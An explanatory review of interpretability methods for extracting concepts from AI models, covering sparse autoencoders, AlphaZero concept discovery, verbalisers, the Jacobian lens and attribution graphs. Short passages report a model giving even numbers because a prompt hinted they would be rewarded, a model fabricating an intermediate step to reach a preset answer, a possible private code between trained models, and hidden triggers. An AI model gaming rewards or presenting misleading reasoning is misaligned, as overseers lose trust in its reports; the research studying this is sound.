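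The patches make discovery harder. Someone who reads the twelve features separately sees twelve concepts and misses the continuous quantity behind them, including how December runs into January. The dictionary still contains that information in the angles between the features' directions, with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart and opposite months 180. People can put the months together easily because they already know the calendar. But if a model had discovered a new physical quantity, they might see only dozens of narrow features with no obvious connection, and would have to compare the features' directions to find the quantity.

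Even a feature that is easy to detect can have effects that don't follow a single direction. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many different contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next word changed. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, usually spread over several directions. Features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, had mostly diffuse effects, as one would expect when the word to copy is different each time. Such a concept is better understood as a step in a procedure than as a topic.

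### Sorting new concepts from known ones

Most features in any dictionary will be things that people already know. The simplest way to find the exceptions is to compare each feature with existing labels and set aside those that match. The remaining features will include merged ones, because a feature for red triangles matches neither "red" nor "triangle" very well. To detect merged features, one can try to rebuild each remaining feature from the directions of known concepts. In the example above, 0.56 of red plus 0.56 of triangle gives the merged direction exactly. The check has to limit how many known concepts it combines, because once people have named as many independent directions as the space has dimensions, some combination of them will match any feature.

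*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuller procedure for finding concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself.

1. They find candidates. AlphaZero's search compares possible continuations of a game. For pairs of a continuation that it preferred and one that it rejected, the researchers look for a direction in the activations that scores the preferred one higher. The machine's own choices take the place of human labels, so nobody needs to know the concept beforehand.

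2. They test whether each candidate is teachable. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that doesn't yet make the same choices in positions where the concept is strong. It trains on some of these positions by imitating the finished network, and the researchers test it on others. If it doesn't improve more than a student that trained on unrelated positions, they drop the candidate. This removes 97.6% of the candidates.

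3. They test for novelty. They run 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero, and extract from each set the directions that best summarise its activations. The human set spans 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's spans 8,269. They then compare how well the two sets of directions rebuild the candidate. This removes a further 27.1%.

4. They show the remaining concepts to people. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and then did better on new ones.

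Out of 1,000 candidates, then, about 24 would pass the test of teachability and 17 or 18 would also pass the test of novelty.

The novelty score for a candidate v is a difference between two errors. If h₁, …, h_k are the k most important directions for the human games and a₁, …, a_k are those for AlphaZero's games, the score is

min_β ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²

Each minimum is the error left by the best combination of the k directions. For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), k = 1, the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction leaves an error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36, so the score is 0.28. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games fit the concept better than those from human games.

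This is a sensible test, but it measures what occurs in human games, not what people know. If players understand an idea that rarely comes up, the score could misclassify it as new. The opposite mistake seems more serious for discovery. The score could misclassify a pattern as known because it is common in human games, even if no player has noticed it.

The procedure also depends on having AlphaZero's own games to compare with human games. A protein model and the biologists who study it learn from largely the same proteins, so the model may have no separate data of its own to compare. Researchers would then have to compare the model's features with what people have written down in databases and textbooks.

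Teachability is the more useful filter for microscope AI because it tests whether examples of a concept are enough to teach it. The test also takes little enough compute to apply to thousands of candidates. But the student network has the same architecture as the teacher and has already learned much of what the teacher has, so it may learn things from a few examples that a person would not. The relevant evidence about people comes from the grandmasters, and there were only four of them. The search also assumes that each concept is a single direction, so it would have trouble with a concept represented as a circle, such as the time of year.

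### Whether sparse autoencoders suit unknown concepts

The best-known criticism of sparse autoencoders is that simpler methods beat them. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read autoencoder features did no better than those that read the raw activations, even when the data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, detected them better than the autoencoder did. Prompting also worked better than the autoencoder for making a model write about a given concept. Partly in response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would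 give autoencoder research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a known concept. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier with labels does better on the original, as expected. But a classifier can't produce a list of concepts that nobody has specified. They argue that autoencoders are useful for finding such concepts, and their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and others published in 2025.

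HypotheSAEs starts with a collection of texts and an outcome, such as news headlines and how many readers clicked on them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. First, a sparse autoencoder turns a numerical summary of each text into feature coefficients. Then a statistical method such as LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, selects the few features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that don't, and describes the difference. The result is a hypothesis such as "headlines that express surprise receive more clicks".

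HypotheSAEs should be compared with other ways of generating hypotheses, and it did better than several of them. According to Peng and colleagues, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or selecting directly from the unprocessed text summaries, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is a joint first author of this defence, so independent comparisons would be welcome. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the approach to describe how language models differ. They turn features of the models' responses into statements, such as that a response puts its information in a table, and measure how much the models differ on each.

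Peng and colleagues also point out that a faulty feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have a description, they can relabel the texts from the description alone and check whether the relationship with the outcome holds. The feature's gaps don't affect this check because it doesn't use the feature. Researchers still need to allow for the number of features they searched. If none of 65,536 features had any real connection with the outcome, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 3,300 false positives. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore generates many hypotheses and uses statistical tests designed for large numbers of them.

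The reply rebuts the claim that autoencoders are useless, since losing to a classifier trained on labels is weak evidence about how they perform on a task that has no labels. It is less convincing on whether autoencoders miss concepts. If turning activations into features loses information about basketball players, it presumably also loses information about concepts that people lack, and checking the hypotheses an autoencoder produces can't reveal what it missed. Autoencoders with frozen random weights have also matched trained ones on some tests, so good scores don't always show that training found the model's concepts.

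Peng and colleagues also use a weaker meaning of "unknown" than microscope AI in the strong sense needs. They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have specified it as the answer to the question. Surprise counts as unknown because the researcher didn't know that it predicted clicks, even though she knows what surprise is. HypotheSAEs mostly discovers new relationships between familiar concepts and outcomes. That can be valuable science, and it is enough for microscope AI in the weak sense, but it doesn't show that the method can find a concept outside human knowledge.

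The check on new data is also harder for a concept of that kind, because people can't yet label proteins for a property they don't understand, whereas anyone can label headlines for surprise. They could test the feature itself, for example by measuring whether new proteins that activate it withstand more heat. Success would be good evidence that the feature tracks something real. But they would still need the network to identify which proteins have the property, so they would have found the concept without yet extracting it.

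## Describing an unfamiliar concept in words

A sparse autoencoder returns a new concept as a numbered direction, such as feature 31,207. People need a description to learn anything from it. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has far too many features to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions.

### Proposing a label and scoring it

Researchers run a large collection of text through the network and pick out the passages where the feature is most active. A language model reads these passages and proposes a label for what they have in common. The researchers then ask a person or another model to predict, from the label alone, where the feature will be active in passages the labeller hasn't seen.

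Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages out of a million, and its label is "dog bites". The label fits 600 passages, and the feature is active in 450 of them. Someone who predicted that the feature is active wherever the label fits would be right 75% of the time (450/600, the label's precision), but she would find only 45% of the active passages (450/1,000, its recall). If the other 550 active passages describe cat scratches and wasp stings, "injuries caused by animals" would be a better label.

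A labeller that sees only the strongest activations can make this mistake. If the 50 most active passages all describe dog bites, a test on strong activations alone would put the label's recall at 100%. A poor choice of inactive passages can hide the other error. Only 150 of the 999,000 inactive passages mention dog bites, so if the test uses 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, the inactive sample will almost certainly include no dog bites, and precision will also appear to be 100%. A fair test needs weak activations as well as strong ones, and inactive passages on closely related subjects.

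Showing the labeller more text can make its explanations vaguer, according to evidence cited by Liu and Deng (2026) in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They also object that even an accurate label describes only where a feature appears, not what the network does with it. They instead multiply a feature's direction by the weight matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token, which shows which words the feature promotes. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". To check this method, they removed features that promote a coherent group of words. In 88–100% of the pairs they tested, removing such a feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparison feature did.

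Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed Liu and Deng's test for a coherent group of words, though this share depends on the thresholds they chose. Some of the other features may help determine which earlier words the network attends to, and a list of words would not describe that role.

Failed labels can help people find new concepts. If a feature clearly affects the network's predictions but every proposed label scores badly, the feature may represent something nobody has named. It may also be poorly learned, since labels would also score badly for a feature that merges two concepts or has gaps.

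### Language models that read activations

Labels describe the entries in a dictionary, so they can't describe anything the dictionary misses. Verbalisers are language models that avoid this limitation by taking an activation as input and describing it in words.

Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, needs no training. Researchers take an activation from one run of a language model and insert it into a prompt in another run. The prompt might ask for the meaning of a word, with the activation in the word's place. The model's answer serves as the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that models can do this to some extent without being trained for it, but that training makes them substantially better.

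In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers they knew from the original text. In one example, a user has asked an assistant for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The model receives an activation from the conversation and has to describe how the assistant engages the user. Karvonen and colleagues built activation oracles, which also answer questions, and found that the answers improve if the oracle first learns to reconstruct the text an activation came from.

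Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on Pan's data, using a simple recipe, and found them unreliable. Rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A more basic problem for microscope AI is that question-answering verbalisers, like probes, need examples with known answers, so they would have to generalise from familiar concepts to new ones.

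The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, doesn't need known answers. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a second language model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation R(z). Training adjusts both to make the average of this error small:

‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers score the result 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. They started both models as copies of the model under study, but the verbaliser produced nonsense. So they first trained the pair on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

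The error formula doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean, so the two models could develop a private code that people would misread as a description. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

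They also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the change. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model the same way, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit didn't contain any word the model went on to write.

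Even so, the descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions in a text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

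### The Jacobian lens

A method that returns only a ranked list of words has less room to invent things. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce one called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they compute

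J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The derivative measures how a small change to h_ℓ,t would shift the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one, t′. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Reading an activation means multiplying it by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary.

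Averaging over prompts separates an activation's general effect on the model's likely output from its effect in a single prompt. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score of "spider" by 4, 0 and 5 in three prompts, and the score of "the" by 6, −6 and 0. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal as a spider to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it at the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In an example closer to what microscope AI needs, the lens showed a protein's biological function while the model processed its raw sequence.

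They use the name J-space for the set of activations that one can build from a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, yet it has a large effect on the model's reasoning. In 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, they split the representation of that step into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept led the model to give the answer that fit the new concept in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

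The model also uses information that doesn't pass through the J-space. While the model was working on a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then named a French author when asked for a famous writer in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another task, the model had to wrap its lines at the same width as the text above. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions didn't move the line break. Removing the most active J-space directions brought performance on multi-step reasoning close to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

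For microscope AI, this means a list of the concepts a model is ready to output as words may leave out much of what it can do. If a superhuman predictor's skill works more like wrapping lines than like answering riddles about spiders, the lens could miss most of it. This is speculative, because the experiments used general language models and familiar tasks. The share of variance also doesn't measure the share of knowledge. Most of the autoencoder features outside the J-space handled low-level grammar and bookkeeping, which are unlikely to interest a biologist.

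What appears in the lens can also depend on the question. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens. A good question can therefore make some hidden information available, but someone has to think of the question. Each direction in the lens corresponds to a single token, so an unnamed concept has no direction of its own, however much the model reasons with it.

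### When there is no word for the concept

A describer can go wrong when one word covers two things, as "jade" did in 1763 for the minerals jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a network trained on measurements of stones has a feature that is active for jadeite but not for nephrite. A language model trained on the books of the time would probably label the feature "jade". If half the jade in the test set is jadeite, this label has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The low precision shows that the label is too broad, but not what is missing. If the researchers ask for a more specific label, the language model might suggest "jade of the finest quality". This could score better if the jadeite happens to be more expensive, but it would still hide that there are two minerals.

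Some describers have this limitation built in. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger trained a language model to describe the first layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They had inspected the layer by hand and found patterns including swirls and crossings. But their training descriptions used only seven shapes, such as corners and ellipses, so the describer never learned to report a swirl or a crossing.

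A verbaliser that writes free text has a much larger vocabulary, but it still learns from human language. Anthropic's autoencoder was first trained on summaries that Claude wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A verbaliser trained this way may describe what a well-read observer would expect to find in an activation, much like the human simulator in the SmartVault. Training on reconstruction should correct some of this, but the reconstructor learned from the same summaries.

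False descriptions are also harder to catch when the concept is unfamiliar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the Korean text by reading it, and their study of false claims covers only claims that can be checked against the text, not claims about the model's own processing. They advise trusting claims that recur, but this is less useful here because a describer with no better word than "jade" will use it every time. They also mention that a model may be unable to put some information into words. A model with a hidden trigger, for example, may be unable to state it even if other interpretability methods can detect it.

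### New words, contrasts and tests on readers

If the right word doesn't exist, people can make one up. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues for this approach. A new word would let people refer to a machine's concept without explaining it each time, and they could combine the new word with words they already have. The owners of the vault could call the mineral "jade-one" and ask whether a plan would leave any jade-one in the building, long before a chemist could tell them what it was.

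*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) shows how to teach such a word to a language model. The method adds a new entry to the model's vocabulary and trains only that entry, using examples of the concept. People can then use the word in prompts. In the paper's experiments, new words controlled flattery, incorrect answers and text length.

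The model can also describe what its new word means. For the word trained on incorrect answers, its description began with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues check such descriptions by putting them into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether they produce the same behaviour. This plug-in evaluation should catch many invented descriptions, since one unrelated to the concept would normally fail.

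However, some descriptions that work on a model mean little to people. Hewitt and colleagues found "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on the model. A description made of such words could pass the plug-in test without teaching people anything. The experiments also used concepts that people already understand, so they show that a model can learn and use a new word, but not that people can learn a new concept from it.

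People can also learn from examples without a definition, as the grandmasters did when they studied AlphaZero's choices. Contrasting pairs are especially useful because each pair can rule out an explanation. If a cheap piece of jadeite activates the feature and an expensive piece of nephrite doesn't, that rules out "finest quality". Jadeite is also denser than nephrite, so someone who weighed enough pairs of equal size would find that only the heavier stone in each pair activated the feature. But a set of examples usually fits several rules, and she might settle on the wrong one if all her jadeite happened to be a brighter green.

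Researchers can test whether a description or a set of examples has taught people anything by asking them to predict whether the feature activates on new cases. Suppose readers see 100 new stones that everyone calls jade, half of which activate the feature. The label "jade" can't separate them, so readers who rely on it will get about 50 right. Readers who learn from a description that density matters might get 95 right. The description is useful if they do better than a group that saw the same training examples without it, but if that group also gets 95 right, the description has added nothing. A language model could stand in for the readers at much lower cost, but machine-only synonyms are a reason to use people for the final test.

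## Tracing the reasoning behind a single prediction

Someone who has learned to recognise jade-one can sort stones, but she can't tell whether a piece will crack in a fire unless she also knows what being jade-one implies about a stone.

Finding a network's concepts doesn't reveal how it connects them. Suppose researchers find representations of Dallas, Austin and Texas in a language model's activations when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model may have used Dallas to retrieve Texas, and then Texas to retrieve Austin. Or it may have memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions of this sort about Dallas, and represented Texas for some unrelated reason. In the first case, people could learn a piece of reasoning that also works for Houston, rather than just a stored answer.

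### Building an attribution graph

To tell such cases apart, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on the way to one prediction. The method is designed for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a running activation for each token, and every layer adds to it. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, while attention layers carry information from one token to another.

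Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this purpose because they describe what an activation contains, not how the next layer transforms it. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in the small model GPT-2, and separated the part of each circuit that depends on the input from the part that doesn't.

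Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k≤l} W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the activation that enters feed-forward layer l, aˡ lists the strengths of the features at that layer, and ŷˡ is the predicted output. Training reduces the prediction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

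The researchers then swap all the feed-forward layers for the transcoder to get a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

To explain a single answer, researchers need a closer match to the original model than the transcoder gives on its own. They therefore fix one prompt and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on it, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale activations at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the original output exactly because it was built to, so the match is no evidence that the features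 are right.

Freezing has the advantage that influences simply add up. The strength of the connection from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the weight between the two. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for naming a capital has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. They contribute 3 and 2, which makes 5. If the "Austin" feature needs at least 4 to become active, neither source is enough alone.

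Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert each connection into a share of its target's total input, multiply the shares along every path to the output, and add the results to measure each node's influence. If Dallas supplies half of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 60% of the input to "Austin", then Dallas's influence on "Austin" through Texas is 30%. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%.

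Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers label them, mostly by hand, and group those that play the same role on this prompt. Finally, they change the activations of a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate features that promote "Austin".

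The researchers tested this by pushing each group's activations below zero in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

A further test replaced the Texas features with California features, found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain this answer. The swap is therefore good evidence for the intermediate step.

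The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut, and an explanation of how it reached the answer has to include both. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated.

The researchers judged that they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In an example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. That figure is for the graph before pruning. The simplified diagrams cover less, and the researchers deliberately didn't measure how much, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate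 a prompt is about mathematics.

Getting a satisfying trace a quarter of the time is impressive for a first attempt on a model that companies used, but it is low for someone who has to rely on the results. If a decision depended on three inferences, and each independently had a one-in-four chance of a satisfying trace, the method would trace all three about 1.6% of the time. The real chance may be higher, since a method that works on one question in a subject may work on related ones. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights anyone can download, so other groups can measure their own success rates.

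### Why the information moved

Freezing the attention patterns removes part of the reasoning from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another.

The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention when they tested their graphs by intervention, so those tests couldn't reveal what was missing.

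Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which scores how relevant an earlier token (the key) is to the current one (the query). If the query's activation is a sum of features aᵢuᵢ and the key's is a sum of features bⱼvⱼ, the score is

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

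where W is a matrix belonging to the head. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that matter most. They also record which heads carried each connection in the graph.

For Aunt Sally, the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally" in these heads only, the model stopped copying the name and predicted typical names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a feature that marks correct answers. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice.

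The improved method has drawbacks. A hundred features on each side make 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues also had to replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at each layer, so influences through the feed-forward layers no longer add up exactly and may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. And because more attention to one token means less for the others, a full explanation has to include why a head did not attend to those others, which researchers still have to work out by hand.

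Other groups approach the same problem by studying the attention heads. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in each token's activation that cause a head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the query-key space, where a head compares tokens, into parts that people can interpret.

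### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately but compute it differently from the layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. The network handles each number separately, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learns these same operations.

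Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a single feature for the whole list, because the sparsity penalty favours that over three features for the network's real operations, much as it favoured a single feature for red triangles. The network doesn't treat this list specially, but someone who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised it and that the first output depended on the second and third inputs.

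A small change to the second input would expose the mistake, because in the network that change doesn't affect the first output. Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the layer it replaces does. This removed the false feature, though some of the other features were slightly wrong. He describes the work as very preliminary, and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a network with superposition.

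Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small model that computes a logical function in known stages. It finds that the transcoder can match the model's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use shows how this could happen. For each feature, it is proportional to tanh(c × n × a), where a is the feature's activation, n is the combined length of everything it writes to all layers, and c is a constant. If c and a are both 1, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer adds tanh(1), or 0.76, to the penalty. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a later layer, the combined length is √2 and the feature adds 0.89 in total. Using a separate feature for the later step would add another 0.76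 instead. The penalty is therefore much smaller when an early feature also writes the later result, whether or not the model works that way.

This makes the direct connection from Dallas to Austin harder to interpret, since the transcoder may have introduced some of it. The step through Texas is better supported because the swap to California changed the original model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues checked more generally how well their graphs predict interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when they deleted the first in the real model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and became much worse over many layers. The graphs are least reliable for long chains of reasoning, which people would presumably most like to learn from a superhuman model.

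### Groups, single features and backups

The Texas "step" in the Dallas graph is a group of features that the researchers put together because single features are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

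An analyst who groups features by hand can arrive at the explanation she expected. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions. But Ameisen and colleagues usually tried interventions over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. An analyst would also find it harder to tell which features belong together for a concept that nobody has named.

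If each feature mattered by itself, researchers could test features one at a time instead of in groups. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* using features that respond to a single word. Deleting such a feature should lower the model's score for that word. They ran the test at each layer for seven combinations of model and autoencoder, and found a statistically significant drop in 178 of the 208 layers.

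The importance of the drop depended on who had trained the autoencoders. With the published set LlamaScope, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96–98% of cases, so a word that had been third would end up sixth or better. Suppressing features from two other sets had a larger effect, even on the same model. A weak effect in such a test may therefore mean that the feature is irrelevant or that the model has other ways to do the same job. Suppressing a whole group of features at once is one way to find out which.

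Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. A graph of a confident answer about Michael Jordan doesn't show these features unless someone thinks to add them. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

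### Features that respond to the word "wait"

For harder problems, it would help to have features for reasoning steps such as checking a result or abandoning a plan. Several groups have looked for these by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with its activations on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests what such comparisons find in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set.

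In each combination they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, they had a language model search for counterexamples by writing texts without reasoning that activated the features, and by rephrasing passages of reasoning so that the features no longer activated. No feature passed all the tests.

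They explain this mathematically. Suppose the activation for a reasoning step has two parts, each of length 1. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other represents the content of the step, which varies from case to case and is spread over 100 directions. In the simplest case, it contributes 0.1 to each (100 × 0.1² = 1). With the sparse autoencoder loss from earlier, λ = 0.4, and a dictionary of exactly these 101 directions, the best coefficients are the original amounts minus λ/2 = 0.2, or zero if the amount was smaller than that. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8, but all 100 coefficients for the content become zero, so the autoencoder's reconstruction omits the content even though it was as large as the cue.

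The tests are strict, but they examine one feature at a time, so they would miss reasoning spread over many features that work together, as the two-step answer about Dallas was. Ma and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust labels like "backtracking" on individual features, but it doesn't rule out better units. Wang and colleagues' passage-level autoencoder, for example, detected many changes of plan without such cue words.

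### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one token, but recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If each graph took an analyst an hour (an invented figure), a 10,000-token solution would take her about five working years. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that as models grow, reasoning emerges that researchers cannot yet trace.

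She could trace only the final answer, but its graph would probably resemble the one for Aunt Sally. The model writes "42" at the end because "42" appears in the line above, and the interesting step may be 6,000 tokens earlier. Lindsey and colleagues have traced influence across only one line of a poem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, they could follow the influence of a planned rhyme such as "rabbit" from the end of the first line to the end of the second. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

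Reading the model's written reasoning is much easier, but it means relying on the model's answers, which microscope AI is supposed to avoid. The written reasoning can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which the model already had a target answer and worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate value that would lead there. The graph showed the answer influencing the steps, although the text looked like a calculation.

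Researchers could save work by combining the two. They could change one written step at a time, let the model continue, and see whether its conclusion changes. They would then build graphs only for the steps that affect the conclusion. This would still miss reasoning that the model never writes down, and it would work badly if the model corrected the altered step.

### One inference on one input

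A successful trace explains a single inference. On this prompt, Texas and the request for a capital together led to "Austin". The claim that the model generally finds the state and then looks up its capital is broader, and the swaps support it only for the few places the researchers tried.

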